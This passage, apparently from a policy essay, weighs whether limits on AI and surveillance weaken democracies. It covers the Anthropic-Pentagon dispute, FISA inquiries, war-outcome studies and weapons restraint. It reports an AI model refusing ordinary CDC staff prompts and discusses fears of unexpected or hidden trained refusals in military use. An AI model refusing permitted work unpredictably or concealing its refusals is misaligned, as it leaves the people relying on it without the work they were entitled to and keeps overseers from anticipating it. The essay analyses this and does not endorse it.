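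For this reason the case is weak evidence about refusals in general. In early 2026 several American companies had strong models and wanted military customers. If all of them had refused the same two uses, or Congress had forbidden those uses, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier. The litigation is also a poor guide to military performance. The parties argued about motives, procedure and the meaning of "manipulate", and nobody in the case compared the American position with China's. Any test of Claude against its replacements in real operations would be secret.

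### A contract term and a trained refusal

Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to decline some requests, running software that detects harmful use and can intervene, and having customers agree to a usage policy. These restrictions carry very different risks in a war.

The detection software on Claude Gov records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two disputed bans were in the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had broken the policy, Claude would not have stopped working as a result, and Anthropic would probably not have known. The company's remedy would have been to complain or sue afterwards, or to decline to supply the next model.

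A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use. Katsas worried about this in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), where he wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This happened at a civilian agency in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. No one suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army in combat could not wait for a fix.

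Katsas's majority connected the two kinds of limit, reasoning that a company able to train the restrictions it wants into a model could build its contractual bans into the next version, whatever the contract said. Government lawyers raised the same worry about undisclosed guardrails at a July hearing before Lin, which Parloff covered live for the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic replied that the department tests every model before using it, with prompts that imitate real work.

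Tests help, but they cannot rule out a rare refusal. If 1,000 varied prompts produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or as many as 300 refusals over 100,000 requests in a campaign. A trained refusal that the department knows about is much less dangerous than a hidden one, because planners can give the task to another model or to a person. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. She was right, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models are black boxes too, which is a reason to test all of them and keep a backup.

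The contract term hardly endangers an operation, but it also does little to prevent abuse, because Anthropic could not watch for violations and a government intent on spying on its citizens would not report itself. A model trained to refuse would be a stronger check on a coup or an illegal surveillance programme, but it might also refuse a lawful order by mistake. That risk is easier to accept in software that handles domestic records than in software that directs air defences.

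### Who should decide

Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either ban. If that was the offer, it was a bad one, because an officer with 90 seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone, and the executive would know less about the situation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei wrote publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides could have resolved this problem by writing the exceptions into the contract beforehand.

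The broader objection to the company's refusal is that it is undemocratic, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. This objection grows stronger as a refusal becomes more effective. If one company refuses and three others sell, it has only turned down some business. If the whole industry refused, a few executives would in effect have set national policy on autonomous weapons, and they might next refuse something that most citizens want.

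Anthropic's defenders can answer that voters don't make the decision under "any lawful use" either. Congress has passed no law on how much human control a weapon needs, so the department applies its own directive. A check that the executive controls offers little protection when the executive may be the abuser, and a supplier's refusal at least makes the question public, as this one did. But this argument supports refusal only as a temporary measure that gives legislators time to act.

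The appeals court's decision may also change how developers refuse. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. A company that states its limits openly in a contract therefore risks exclusion from all Pentagon work. Another company with the same scruples could stay out of the market, drop its limits, or train them into the model without telling the Pentagon. The last option would create the hidden refusals that the Pentagon's lawyers say they fear.

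## Official inquiries into what limits on surveillance cost

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans led to lawsuits about the government's motives, and nobody had to prove how useful such surveillance is. Official investigators have examined its usefulness several times since the 1970s, often with access to secret files. They studied tools older than today's AI, but they could check claims about lost capability against real cases.

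### The 1978 act

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters inside the United States and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. Officials often justified such work as defence against foreign enemies. Presidents Johnson and Nixon suspected that foreign governments controlled the movement against the Vietnam War, so the CIA gathered files on more than 7,000 Americans. The CIA found little sign of foreign control, and its officers could have spent that time on the Soviet Union.

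Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

There is little sign that requiring court approval for wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) handicapped the United States in the Cold War. The FBI used FISA wiretaps against Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union, and a jury convicted him in 1986. The FISA court approved virtually every application before 2001. That could mean the requirement did little to hinder investigations, or that agents did not apply when they expected a refusal.

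After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised surveillance without court approval, which offered a test of how much the approval requirement had hindered intelligence work. When the inspectors general of five agencies reviewed the programme in 2009, most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming a case in which it had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success. Secrecy was partly to blame, since few CIA analysts were allowed to know that the programme existed.

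### The wall before 9/11

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, found the best official evidence that limits on surveillance can do serious harm. FISA wiretaps were easier to justify than criminal ones, so judges and officials worried that prosecutors would use them to get around the normal rules. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for passing information from FBI intelligence investigations to criminal prosecutors, and agents came to call the resulting barrier "the wall".

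In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An experienced agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole* wanted to help find him. An FBI analyst told the agent to stay out of the search because he worked on criminal cases. The FBI gave the search to a new agent, who had 30 days to complete it. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

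The Commission concluded in 2004 that the analyst had misread the rules, and that the experienced agent could lawfully have joined the search as part of the *Cole* investigation. Officials had misunderstood the 1995 procedures almost from the start. Still, the mistakes people make when they try to obey a complicated rule are among the harms it does. In 2002 FISA's appeals court ruled that the 1978 act had never required the wall. The wall also doesn't explain why the CIA took until August 2001 to put Mihdhar on a watchlist, when it had known since early 2000 that he held an American visa.

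### Twelve cases from the phone records

After 2001 the NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed this in 2013, intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of the cases involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch, examined those twelve one by one.

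An analyst with reasonable suspicion about a phone number could look up its contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, these three steps reach about 422,000 numbers. Searching this way had real advantages over asking phone companies for one suspect's records. Analysts got results almost at once instead of after days or longer, could search five years of calls instead of the 18 months that companies had to keep, and could see a suspect's indirect contacts.

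The Board then checked whether these advantages had changed any outcome. In January 2014 it reported that it had not found "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven cases the records had added or confirmed details, nearly all of which the FBI also obtained by other means. In five they had shown that a known suspect or plot had no link to the United States, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. The programme had arguably identified one unknown terrorism suspect in seven years, and he was not planning an attack.

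The Board applied a fair test. It accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be valuable even if it never stops an attack, so it asked whether the agencies could have got similar results by less intrusive means. It thought they could have in nearly every case.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could search them with a court's approval. The NSA had abandoned this replacement program by 2020, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

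The two inquiries agree about Mihdhar, though they seem to support opposite conclusions about limits on surveillance. Defenders of the phone records programme argued that it would have exposed him, because he had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board answered that the agencies already had enough information to find him and had failed to share it. Limits on sharing what the government already held did more damage than a limit on collecting everyone's records would have done. However, both inquiries studied terrorism, and a foreign state's trained spies may be harder to find by ordinary means.

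### The Board on Section 702

The Board has been much more favourable to Section 702, the 2008 addition to FISA that lets agencies collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad from American companies. In 2014 it called the programme "valuable and effective", in a summary quoted in *PCLOB* by the privacy blogger Dissent (2014). In 2023 it again thought the country safer with the programme but found "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", as Reason reported, mainly because agencies searched the collected messages for information about Americans. Three of its five members wanted a judge to approve such searches.

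Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that the programme had helped to capture terrorists and defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Section 702 information appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The figure measures how often officials use the information, but not how often it changed a decision or whether they could have obtained it another way.

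The staff also had less independence than in 2014. President Trump had pushed out the Board's Democratic members, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The only remaining member, Beth Williams, had dissented from the 2023 report. But earlier boards with a full membership also thought the programme valuable, so that conclusion does not depend on her.

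In 2024 Congress required the FBI to get approval from its own lawyers and write down a reason before searching surveillance data for an American, according to the intelligence agencies' *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026). The FBI had already begun to tighten its rules. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net.

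A drop of 94 per cent could mean that the FBI lost something important. The government told the Board's staff that agents were avoiding searches partly because of paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear for their careers, and the staff worried that the FBI might miss a threat as a result. This resembles what happened with the wall. But the FBI clearly didn't need all of the earlier searches. According to the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties research group, agents had run unjustified searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. One critic told CyberScoop that outside audits still depend on the FBI to log its searches properly.

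### Losing the law or adding a warrant

Congress extended Section 702 twice in April 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that the administration wanted an 18-month extension without reforms. The Senate declined to take up a three-year bill from the House, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law then lapsed in June, but collection has continued under existing court orders.

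In November the heads of intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA warned Congress that delay in renewing surveillance powers would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms, and one of their main goals was a warrant requirement (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

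The two sides are arguing about limits of very different sizes. If Section 702 ends permanently, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. In 2007 Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, said that an application for one phone number took about 200 hours. At that rate, applications for the 349,823 targets of 2025 would occupy 35,000 people for a year. McConnell was arguing for a looser law and may have exaggerated, but even at a tenth of his figure the agencies would have to drop many targets. The handicap objection is right about this limit, which would directly reduce spying on foreign governments.

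A warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages would leave the collection alone. At McConnell's rate, warrants for all 7,413 searches in 2025 would take about 740 people a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the FBI's staff. The real number would probably be lower, since reform bills usually exempt emergencies, searches with the person's consent and some cyber defence. An amendment with such exceptions failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212, in April 2024. (Foreigners would gain nothing from this rule, and European courts have objected to their lack of protection.)

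The agencies' main objection, ahead of staff time, is that a warrant requirement would bar some searches early in an investigation, when an agent may have a name and a suspicion but no probable cause.

### Data that agencies can buy

Neither FISA nor Section 702 stops an agency from buying data on the open market. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two groups that supported Anthropic in court, describes this trade. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers combine and sell the records. Military customers bought data that one broker had gathered through a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The NSA and other defence agencies bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

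The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data, which the agency said it had given five times. Based on that count, a warrant requirement would have hindered the agency very little.

American agencies have a reasonable case for buying data from brokers. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that such information would be top secret if spies had collected it by traditional methods. A Chinese front company might buy the same data, so a ban on purchases by American agencies alone would limit only one side. The obvious remedy is to restrict sales. In 2024 Congress barred brokers from supplying sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it left American agencies free to buy. Advisers to the director of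 national intelligence had warned in 2022 that people could misuse purchased data to pry into private lives, and noted that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices.

Suppose an analyst using such data needs two hours to work out who carries a phone and whom that person meets. A million phones would then take roughly 1,000 analysts a year, and no agency would spare that many. The ACLU and CDT point out that AI can match unnamed phones to people, add their browsing records and social media posts, and do this for everyone in the data.

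### Where domestic and foreign surveillance meet

Most domestic surveillance has no obvious bearing on a contest with China. Beijing can search its own citizens' messages without an independent judge's approval, but that does not help it read Americans' messages. A warrant requirement for Americans would not stop the NSA from collecting and reading a Chinese official's messages, including those sent to Americans.

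In counterintelligence, the effect of a warrant requirement would depend on where the FBI starts. If it already knows that a Chinese officer is recruiting engineers, it can start with the officer. If it starts with an engineer who is behaving oddly, a search for the engineer's name might reveal a handler nobody had noticed, so a warrant requirement would hinder the FBI more. Even then, the loss would be limited, because the FBI can search raw data from only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets.

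The agencies' strongest argument concerns cyber defence. Foreign hackers often work through computers inside the United States, where the law restricts NSA surveillance. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told senators in 2021 that adversaries were exploiting this blind spot. That year the FBI made about 1.9 million searches to identify possible victims of foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Agents could hardly show probable cause against a hacked power company, although the company could consent to a search.

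However, court approval can be compatible with cyber defence. In December 2023 the FBI used court orders to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked to hide attacks on infrastructure.

Investigating foreign influence carries the greatest danger of abuse. To uncover a covert Russian campaign, analysts may have to read Americans' political posts, and most people who repeat the campaign's claims are not agents. The CIA's files on the anti-war movement began with a similar suspicion of foreign influence. FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Board's staff. The increase is a good reason to have someone outside the FBI approve the searches, although it doesn't prove abuse, since foreign governments do target such people.

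### From older tools to AI

The Board's finding about phone records applies only partly to AI. Human analysts got little from those records that they could not have found with targeted requests. An AI system that also had location data, purchases and messages might find connections that the analysts missed. But that is not a safe assumption, because the agencies also claimed successes for the phone records until the Board checked those claims.

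Searching a whole population for foreign agents is also likely to flag far more innocent people than agents. Suppose there are 1,000 agents among 260 million adults, and a model detects 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag 900 agents and about 260,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 290 will be correct. Spending an hour on each flag would take 130 analysts a full year. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but known spies are so rare that its accuracy would be hard to measure. Investigators have much better odds when they follow the contacts of a known foreign officer, which a ban on mass surveillance would still allow.

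The example of the wall applies more directly to AI. The FBI analyst kept a colleague out of a lawful search because the rules were confusing, and a model trained on confusing rules could make the same mistake thousands of times. If the rules were clear, software could check within seconds who may see a report and send it to them, which would have been more useful in August 2001 than another database.

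The main safeguard in the 2024 reforms, approval for each search, does not fit AI well. A lawyer can review a request to look up one name, but an AI system could read everything the FBI holds and report whatever seemed suspicious without anyone entering a name. If the law counted this as one search, a single approval would expose everybody. If it counted a separate search for each American whose messages the system read, lawyers might have to approve millions of searches, which would amount to a ban. A workable rule might limit what the system may report about Americans and require a judge's approval before an official sees a name.

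To learn what a government would lose under such a rule, someone with access to secret files and no stake in the answer would have to review uses of AI the way the Board reviewed the twelve cases. The Board had five members when it did that review and one in April 2026.

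## Historical studies of democracies at war and of weapons restraint

The fear that free governments fight badly is much older than AI. Critics of democracy have cited Athens's defeat by authoritarian Sparta ever since Thucydides described it. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2002) quotes John F. Kennedy's view that when democracy competes with a system "built primarily for war, it is at a disadvantage". Political scientists have tested this claim against two centuries of wars. Historians have also studied cases in which democracies gave up a weapon or put a lock on it while a rival did not.

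### Who wins wars

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies lose wars less often than autocracies. By their count, democracies have won more than three quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815. If checks on leaders were a serious handicap in war, democracies should lose more often than autocracies.

They combined a standard list of wars between states with the POLITY index, which scores countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Their main analysis covers 197 cases, where each case is one country's part in a war that it won or lost.

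| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when another state attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

They then used a statistical model to allow for each side's military and industrial strength, its allies, the quality of its troops, its strategy and the terrain. Democracies still did better, particularly in the wars they started.

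Reiter and Stam offer two explanations for why democracies win wars. The first is that elected leaders expect voters to punish them for a lost war, so they start only wars they are confident of winning. A free press and frank generals also help them judge their chances. The second is that soldiers show more initiative and better leadership in battle if they come from a society that values the individual. The book rejects two popular alternatives, that democracies win because they are richer and that other democracies come to their aid.

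If the first explanation is right, a check that makes a leader hesitate could be an advantage rather than a handicap, because it could improve a country's record by keeping it out of bad wars. But this explanation has little bearing on a war that an autocracy starts, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The right-hand column is more relevant to such a war, and the democracies' advantage in that column is based on 19 cases.

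### The recount

Desch argued that most of the wars in such counts are poor tests. In some, a democracy had more than twice its opponent's strength on most measures, and in others its partners did most of the fighting. Reiter and Stam, for example, credit Britain and the United States with separate victories over Nazi Germany, although about 85 per cent of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the war. Desch set aside 54 of 75 wars for reasons like these. The more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21. If each side had an even chance in every war, the more democratic side would win at least 12 about one time in three.

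He also found that Britain, Israel and the United States account for about three quarters of the victories by the most democratic states. The pattern may therefore be due more to those countries' wealth, geography and allies than to their elections. Britain has won about four fifths of its wars since 1648, a record that began long before most Britons could vote.

Reiter and Stam replied that discarding so many cases had skewed the results, according to the summary of a follow-up exchange, *Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2003). They had a point, because if democracies pick weak opponents, the theory predicts lopsided wars, and removing those wars removes the evidence for it. But lopsided wars cannot show that a democracy would beat an equal, which is what Americans who worry about China want to know.

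Scholars also disputed what counts as winning. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) defended the usual method of judging victory by whether an army achieved its operational goals. Counting long-term benefits instead would reclassify some Israeli victories as draws, and Germany's conquests of Poland and France and Iraq's conquest of Kuwait as defeats for autocracies.

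Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found more damaging problems in the main analysis. It left out draws, although a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid stalemates as well as defeats, and it had no separate category for countries that joined a war already under way. When Downes added both, democracies still won somewhat more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The counts are so low that a few cases can change the result. If democracies had started three more wars that ended in draws, their record would have fallen from 14 wins in 15 (93 per cent) to 14 in 18 (78 per cent).

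Reiter and Stam replied that Downes should have separated dictatorships from mixed regimes, which they said perform worst. Downes reports in *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011) that separating them explained the results no better.

Downes's main example was Vietnam. In 1965 President Johnson's senior officials expected escalation to bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic programme. Reiter regards Vietnam as an exception, but in this case electoral pressure helped push a democracy into a bad war instead of keeping it out.

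Neither side in this debate found that democracies lose wars more often. Desch, one of the harshest critics, concluded that regime type hardly matters in either direction. These findings count against the broadest form of the handicap objection, which treats accountable government itself as a weakness. The claim that accountability wins wars has weaker support, because the result depends on which wars a researcher includes.

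### Elections, checks and secrecy

The statistics compare types of government and cannot isolate the effect of checks on a leader. Constraints on the chief executive account for at most four of the ten points on POLITY's democracy scale. The rest come from how a country chooses its leaders and how freely people compete for power. A country could lose its independent courts and still score fairly well if it held competitive elections. None of the models includes a measure of rules on how soldiers may use a weapon.

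The closest evidence concerns covert action. Reiter and Stam argue that leaders who act in secret do not need public consent, and that democracies then behave more like other states and start doomed ventures. The usual example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that the CIA organised in 1961. This suggests that a leader who evades a check may make worse decisions. However, Reiter accepts that secrecy also helps a surprise attack succeed, and Downes objected that one cannot tell from the theory which effect is larger. Historians also know more about secret operations that failed than about those that stayed secret.

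Downes thought relations between politicians and generals were a more promising explanation than public debate. Saddam Hussein crippled his army with purges, an extreme form of coup-proofing. But some autocracies have worked well with their commanders, and elected leaders can also lose the benefit of frank advice by refusing to hear it. Johnson shut the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of crucial discussions and misled them.

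AI may also weaken one of the two proposed advantages, because the initiative of soldiers from free societies will matter less if drones and software replace infantry. Democracies would keep the other advantage, choosing wars carefully, unless fast systems or cheap, bloodless attacks gave leaders less reason to seek consent.

### The biological weapons the United States gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. A six-month government-wide review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. The decision was one-sided, as Nixon did not make it depend on what the Soviet Union did. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. In 1972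 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

At about the same time, the Soviet leadership secretly began a new and much larger programme. Its scientists used genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants worked on the weapons. The West did not learn the programme's full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

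The United States gave up biological weapons even though they probably worked. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that secret US field trials had shown they could kill on a mass scale. The article suggests that Nixon wanted to mislead poorer hostile countries into thinking that germ weapons were not worth the effort. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had much to gain if nobody acquired a "poor man's atomic bomb".

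The nuclear arsenal is also the main reason the United States lost so little. It could no longer answer a biological attack in kind, but it could threaten a far worse response. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general, later said that chemical weapons had become a secondary means of war once nuclear weapons existed. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, which are slower and harder to control.

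Secrecy limited what Moscow could gain. A government cannot deter or coerce anyone with an arsenal that it denies having, so the Soviet weapons could have helped only in a war. In a war they might have been terrible, because Western troops and civilians had no protection against some of the engineered strains. An American stockpile would not have protected them, but better intelligence and more defensive research might have, and Nixon's decision allowed both. The Soviet program also killed at least 66 people at home in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

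American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow. Evidence of Soviet motives is thin because the documents are still secret and most witnesses were civilian scientists who never saw the highest-level decisions. Zilinskas gives a leading role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov probably warned that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons, because citing a military need was the quickest way to get money. He reportedly said the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

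The United States also made its promise of restraint even harder to believe. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The 1972 convention provided no inspections that could have settled the matter for either side.

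The case supports giving up a weapon unilaterally when a stronger deterrent can take its place. It does not apply well to military AI in general, because an army has no routine use for plague but can use one AI model to plan supply convoys, translate intercepted calls and find targets. Nuclear weapons also cannot replace AI in the many conflicts where nobody would use them. The comparison works better for a narrow ban on a use of AI that endangers the country using it, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

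### Landmines on Russia's border

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or approaches them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012 and destroyed their stocks, even though Russia kept its own.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. The ministers said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed the freedom to choose any weapons that would help defend NATO's eastern border. Finnish commanders had pointed to Russia's massed infantry attacks in Ukraine. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland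 and in February 2026 for Poland.

This is the best recent example in favour of the handicap objection. Five democracies with good reason to fear Russia decided that they could no longer safely accept a limit that Russia ignored. Their military argument is sensible. A small army cannot guard all of Finland's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and mines slow an attacker where there are no soldiers. Minefields did much to stall Ukraine's offensive in 2023. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, but enemy engineers can clear those more easily when no anti-personnel mines protect them.

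It is less certain how much the limit had weakened the five countries' defences. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a review of 26 conflicts that found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. The treaty also permits mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, though these need someone to watch them. Norway, which has a much shorter border with Russia, stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. Mines kill and injure mostly civilians, often years after a war. Nobody has attacked the five countries since they joined the treaty, so their withdrawal is evidence of what their governments expect, not of a battle lost for lack of mines.

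The treaty's exit rules probably influenced the timing. A member can leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that expects to need mines must therefore leave in peacetime. The rule was meant to hold members to their promise during war, but it also gave countries next to Russia a reason to leave early. Ukraine, a member already at war, could not leave until the war ended, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

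The Baltic states became legally free to use mines a little over nine months after the ministers' recommendation. They then had to buy or make the mines and train soldiers to lay them. AI could be easier to deploy, because an army can copy software to thousands of machines in a day. But a government that forbids an AI use today cannot be nearly as sure what it is giving up as one that forbids mines. Commanders have known for a century what mines do, while the value of an AI system may change with its next version.

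### Locks on nuclear weapons

Kennedy had remarked on the disadvantage of democracies, but he still imposed one of the strictest technical limits any army has accepted. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry to guard them. The sentry could hardly have stopped an allied pilot from taking off. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called *permissive action links*, for the nuclear weapons that the United States had spread among NATO forces in Europe. The locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

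Officers objected that a code might arrive too late, or never arrive if a Soviet strike had cut communications, and that a lock was one more part that could fail. Emil Michael and Judge Katsas raised similar worries about AI.

No public evidence shows that the locks made the forces less ready. NATO kept nuclear-armed aircraft on alert, able to take off within about 15 minutes. Engineers made the locks more reliable over time, and commanders could send out codes early as a crisis grew. Minuteman missile crews can also launch within minutes of receiving an order, despite the rule that no one person may control a nuclear weapon. Two officers in an underground bunker must turn their keys together, and normally a crew in a second bunker must do the same.

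Requiring a second officer to turn a key can make an unauthorised launch much less likely with little loss of reliability. Suppose one officer in 10,000 would launch without authority, and one in 100 would fail to act on a genuine order. If the two officers' choices are independent, the second key cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and raises the chance that a genuine order fails from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A military can make up for the failures by assigning more missiles to important targets. The benefit shrinks if one officer can bully or persuade the other.

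Some commanders may have defeated the locks to keep their missiles ready. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denied it. The Navy avoided coded locks on its missile submarines, where they would have reduced readiness most, until the 1990s. It argued that a submerged crew might lose contact with headquarters, and it relied instead on requiring several officers to cooperate in a launch.

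The locks may even have made the forces stronger. Congress was uneasy about American bombs on allied aircraft, and without better control it might have pressed the Pentagon to bring them back under American guard, where they would have taken longer to use. The Soviet leadership was at least as afraid of losing control of its weapons and also built strict central controls.

No country has fought a nuclear war since these systems entered service, so nobody knows how they would perform in one. The checks stop a pilot or a missile crew from acting without the president, but no second official has to approve the president's order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

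An AI version of these checks would face further problems. Missile crews are responsible for one decision that they expect never to carry out, while a targeting system may produce hundreds of decisions a day, which encourages the kind of cursory approval that officers described in Gaza. Two copies of one AI model would also be a poor choice to hold the two keys, because whatever caused an error in one would probably cause an error in the other. The rule depends on two parties who can fail in different ways, such as a person and a machine, or officials from separate institutions.

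### Usefulness, substitutes and reversal

What a country loses by giving up a weapon depends more on what the weapon adds to its other capabilities than on how useful it is alone. Germs could have killed millions, but they added little to what the United States could already do with nuclear weapons. Landmines are far less destructive, but a country with a small army and a long border finds them hard to replace. The same is true of limits on AI. A ban on letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons does little to weaken a country whose officers can already launch within minutes. A ban on terminal guidance for drones greatly weakens an army that has no other way to counter jamming, but it matters less to one with plenty of fibre-optic cable to control its drones.

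A substitute helps only if the army has it when the war begins. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it found willing suppliers at once but could not replace Claude as quickly. A government that wants to forbid a use could considerably reduce the military disadvantage by paying for the alternative first.

Whether a country can reverse a limit in time also depends on how long the reversal takes and how much warning of war it gets. Suppose a country needs nine months to lift a limit and another year to build what the limit had forbidden. With three years' warning, the limit would hardly weaken it in that war. With three months' warning, it would fight the first year and a half without the weapon. Reversing a ban on developing a kind of AI involves this long delay, but reversing a rule that a person must approve each strike need not, if engineers have already built and tested the software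 to work without approval, much as Morgan and colleagues recommended.

Only some limits should be easy to reverse. A president who can suspend a requirement for human approval in an afternoon because of an invasion can also do so because of a protest. Rules on fighting a foreign enemy can be quick to lift, preferably with the agreement of more than one official, but rules against using armed machines on a country's own citizens should be very hard to lift.

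## Studies of autocracies' own problems in controlling AI and armies

A limit puts a democracy at a disadvantage only if its rival can do what the limit forbids. China's published rules forbid its armed forces almost nothing they would want to do with AI, but an army can face obstacles other than rules. A ruler may distrust the generals who would use the new systems, and officers may feed those systems false reports. Most published research on such obstacles is about China. Foreigners can't inspect Chinese systems, so much of it relies on what the Chinese military publishes for its own officers.

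### Human command in the army's newspaper

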